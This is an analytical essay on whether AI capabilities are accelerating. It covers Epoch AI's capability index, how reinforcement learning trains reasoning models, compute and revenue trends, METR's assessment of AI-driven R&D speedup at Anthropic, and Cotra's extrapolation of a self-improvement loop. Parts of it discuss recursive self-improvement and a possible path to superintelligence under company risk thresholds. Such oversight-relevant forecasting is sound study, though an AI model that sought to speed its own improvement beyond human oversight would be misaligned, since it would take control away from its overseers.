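A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. An old model and a new one can still be compared if they have no benchmark in common, because models in between have scores on both kinds of test. The units are arbitrary, so GPT-5's 150 points against Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% better.

According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. METR's measure shows a smaller speedup of 40%, in October 2024. Two years at Epoch's faster rate add 30 points, which would have taken almost four years at the old rate, so the field ended up nearly two years ahead of its old trend. No single model was ten years ahead, so in the terms used for older technologies this was a burst rather than a large discontinuity.

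Reasoning models may have caused the speed-up even though its estimated start, April 2024, is five months before the first one. The estimate comes from fitting two lines that have to meet, which could make the date too early. Suppose reasoning models brought a one-off jump of 3 points and raised the rate of progress from 8 to 15 points a year. The new line, extended backwards, would meet the old one 3 ÷ (15 − 8) years before the jump, or about five months.

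Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to early results and checking how well each predicted later ones. On the index, on METR's time horizons and on a set of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the later results nearly as well, so the data don't rule out a gradual speedup.

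A fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no speedup. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on. There was only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. Still, the three measures that did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, and the fact that a computer can check answers in those fields may help explain the speedup.

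### What reasoning models changed

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers start with a pretrained model and give it problems with answers that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The model attempts each problem many times. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

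Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times. In a version of the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published, each attempt scores 1 or 0, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and these numbers determine how strongly each attempt pushes the weights. Nobody tells the model how to reason, but if checking its work leads to right answers more often, it will learn to check its work more often.

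If all 16 attempts fail, every number is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore works only if a model can already solve some of the problems by luck, which may explain why it didn't succeed with earlier, weaker language models.

DeepSeek's results show that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without a new architecture. In January 2025, the company reported that this training alone had raised its R1-Zero model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

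If training compute grows 3.5-fold a year and better methods add a threefold gain, together they are worth about a tenfold gain each year. The tenfold gain from reasoning models was then roughly one year of ordinary progress arriving at once, or two years of progress in methods. A one-time gain can explain a jump in Epoch AI's index, but it doesn't explain why the index also rose more steeply afterward.

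The same discovery could have made the slope steeper in at least two ways. First, the gain from reasoning training may grow with the compute used for it, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. Second, developers began by using very little compute for reasoning training, so they could increase it much faster than their total training compute. If it began at 1% of the total and grew tenfold every six months, while the total grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach half the total in about 14 months. After that, it could hardly grow faster than the total.

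Some people therefore expected progress to slow down again in 2026 or 2027. At Anthropic it sped up instead, so either reasoning training had more gains left than they thought or something else had become the main source of progress.

### Whether compute explains it

Steady growth in compute can explain steady progress, even very fast progress, but a change of pace requires compute to start growing faster or developers to find a better use for it. In 2024 developers found a better use in reasoning models, which can improve their answers by working for longer. Companies could now get better results by using more compute when a model is answering, as well as during training. Epoch AI's curves can't separate the effect of this change from the effects of heavier reinforcement learning and long written reasoning because, as Epoch notes, all three arrived within the same few months.

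Revenue also grew faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. More revenue pays for more compute. But much of the increase in the growth rate came from a change in which company was biggest. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If OpenAI starts with 80% of their combined revenue and Anthropic with 20%, and they grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, the combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

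The same thing can happen to a graph of the best AI models when a faster-improving company takes the lead. Looking at one company over time avoids this problem, which is partly why METR's work at Anthropic is useful. METR was confident that a faster rise in training compute had not caused the speedup there, and this is the strongest evidence against compute as the cause of the second change of pace.

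Compute still matters, because Anthropic needs chips to run experiments and to run the copies of Claude that help its researchers. METR's statement covers only training. Compute may also grow faster from now on. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in those chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

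### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The March 2024 to October 2025 period already includes the first year of reasoning models, so this speedup comes on top of much of the earlier speedup.

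The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how the estimate varies with the analysis, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives Anthropic's earlier figure.

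| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without METR's newest models | 1.7 |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The bottom of that range is close to no speedup. The figure falls to 1.4 when other developers are included. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's older scores are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

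How sudden the progress looks depends a good deal on whether unreleased models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. Anthropic's numbers gave that reading some support. Its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year on its index. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, a later but weaker model, was only 1 point above the trend.

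Mowshowitz argues that the single step no longer fits the data once the newer internal models are included. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. But including them will make the last part of the curve look too steep if an analyst dates new models from the end of training and old ones from their release.

METR attributes most of the current speedup, perhaps 80%, to AI, but calls that figure very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR also thinks that other causes probably contributed a lot when the speedup began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

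Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public version, and it removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and might help others go faster. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than it should.

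METR says it may have underestimated the speedup if the latest growth rates are a sign of more to come. It says it may also have overestimated the speedup, either because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check or if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. A test on ordinary office work suggests that the index's bias towards easily checked tasks is a serious concern. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

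Even so, METR's conclusion deserves more weight than a company's announcement. METR took no payment for the assessment, and the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic's own figures are larger. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. In a post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. That estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

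More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, because programmers who can get code with little effort will ask for a lot that they wouldn't have bothered to write. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, tried to work out what this implies for research output. If each line was as useful as before, every standard economic model that Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that each line was as useful as before.

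People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower, according to The Indian Express. METR later estimated that the tools had come to make developers about 20% faster. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence.

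A better approach is to assign people to different models at random. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot of this kind. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Both groups had AI help, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But a program's speed is easy to measure, and AI may help researchers less with work that is harder to measure, such as deciding what to study.

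All of this evidence points to help that has grown with successive models, though the measures differ too much to put on one graph.

| When | What was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Experienced developers with and without AI tools | 19% slower with AI |
| Start of 2026 | Research engineering at AI companies, by one estimate | 1.4 times as fast |
| Shortly before the Mythos Preview announcement | Research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, by the same estimate | 1.6 times as fast |
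| With Mythos 5 | Anthropic staff's own guesses | about 6 times as productive |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff's own guesses | about 12 times as productive |

*My picture of the present in AI* gives the two figures for research engineering and attributes the rise to better models, better tools and people learning how to use them. People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, and that there are a few signs that fully independent contributions will soon matter more. McCandlish likewise summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

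### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that AI's work caused the increase, rather than faster growth in compute or something else.

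At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because an expected speedup is enough to meet the threshold. But the announcement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Anthropic was making a forecast about its future models, while METR was estimating what had already happened.

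Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

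### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

Progress in AI comes from better methods multiplied by more training compute. If each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, the total is two. For the total to double to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, which means they must improve about three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

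Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If experiment compute stays fixed, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, AI is making Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster. She calls this figure very uncertain but notes that it is close to the 12-fold gain the staff reported. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

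The tenfold figure depends heavily on the square root. If labour counts for more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of discovery takes about 5 times as much labour. With an exponent of 0.3, it takes 39 times as much. Researchers don't know the true exponent, and it may change when AI does most of the work. The staff's guesses agree with the tenfold figure, but they are weak support because METR gave them little weight.

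Cotra's assumptions also make the next doubling harder. For the total to rise from four units to eight with compute still contributing one, methods would have to contribute seven, which requires 49 times the original labour. The first doubling requires nine times the original labour, so labour would have to grow more than fivefold again, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If AI's help doubled every four months, this would take about ten months, so a further doubling within a year is possible on her assumptions. If the help grew more slowly, the overall pace might rise only gradually. Whether the loop then keeps accelerating depends on the returns to software research, r, and one doubling of the pace can't show whether r is above or below 1.

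METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in ideas, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident in that conclusion. Cotra's forecast therefore remains possible, though METR's finding does not establish it as the most likely outcome.

### Whether one breakthrough began the loop

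If METR is right, a feedback loop has started at Anthropic. That would be important support for Good and Yudkowsky, who predicted such a loop long before anyone could observe one, but much weaker support for the idea that a single breakthrough would start it.

AI tools became more helpful to developers over many model releases. Early tools slowed some developers down, later ones made engineers perhaps 50% faster, and by 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. People directed most of the research throughout. No small team found a new design that let its system take over, as in the scenario Hanson disputed. This record is consistent with a long series of improvements funded by fast-growing revenue.

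The best argument against this reading is that reasoning training was the breakthrough and led to everything since. An AI agent can work on a program for hours only if it can plan, notice its mistakes and try again, and developers taught models to do this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. The timing fits this argument, since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024 and the speedup at Anthropic began about a year later. The gains from reasoning models and the speedup are also both clearest in programming and mathematics, where this training works best.

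The strength of this case depends on how much later the loop would have started without reasoning models. If the method gave only a one-time gain equivalent to ten times more compute, ordinary language models might have reached the same point about a year later. But Epoch AI found that reasoning models also improved two to three times as fast as other models. At the old rate, two years of that progress would have taken four to six years. This one discovery may therefore have brought the loop forward by several years, if the method itself caused the faster improvement. But compute deserves much of the credit if the improvement came mainly from companies spending heavily on a kind of training they had neglected.

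A more recent discovery may also have contributed to the speedup of late 2025. METR thinks causes other than AI's help mattered a great deal then, and Anthropic kept the details secret because they might give its rivals a roadmap. That secrecy is some evidence of a discovery, since a company has more reason to hide a method others could copy than its staff's heavy use of Claude. But Anthropic would also have reason to hide many small improvements, and Mythos Preview was only about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend. Reasoning training is the only single discovery that public evidence gives good reason to credit with starting the loop, and it took two more years of work and spending before the loop had much effect.
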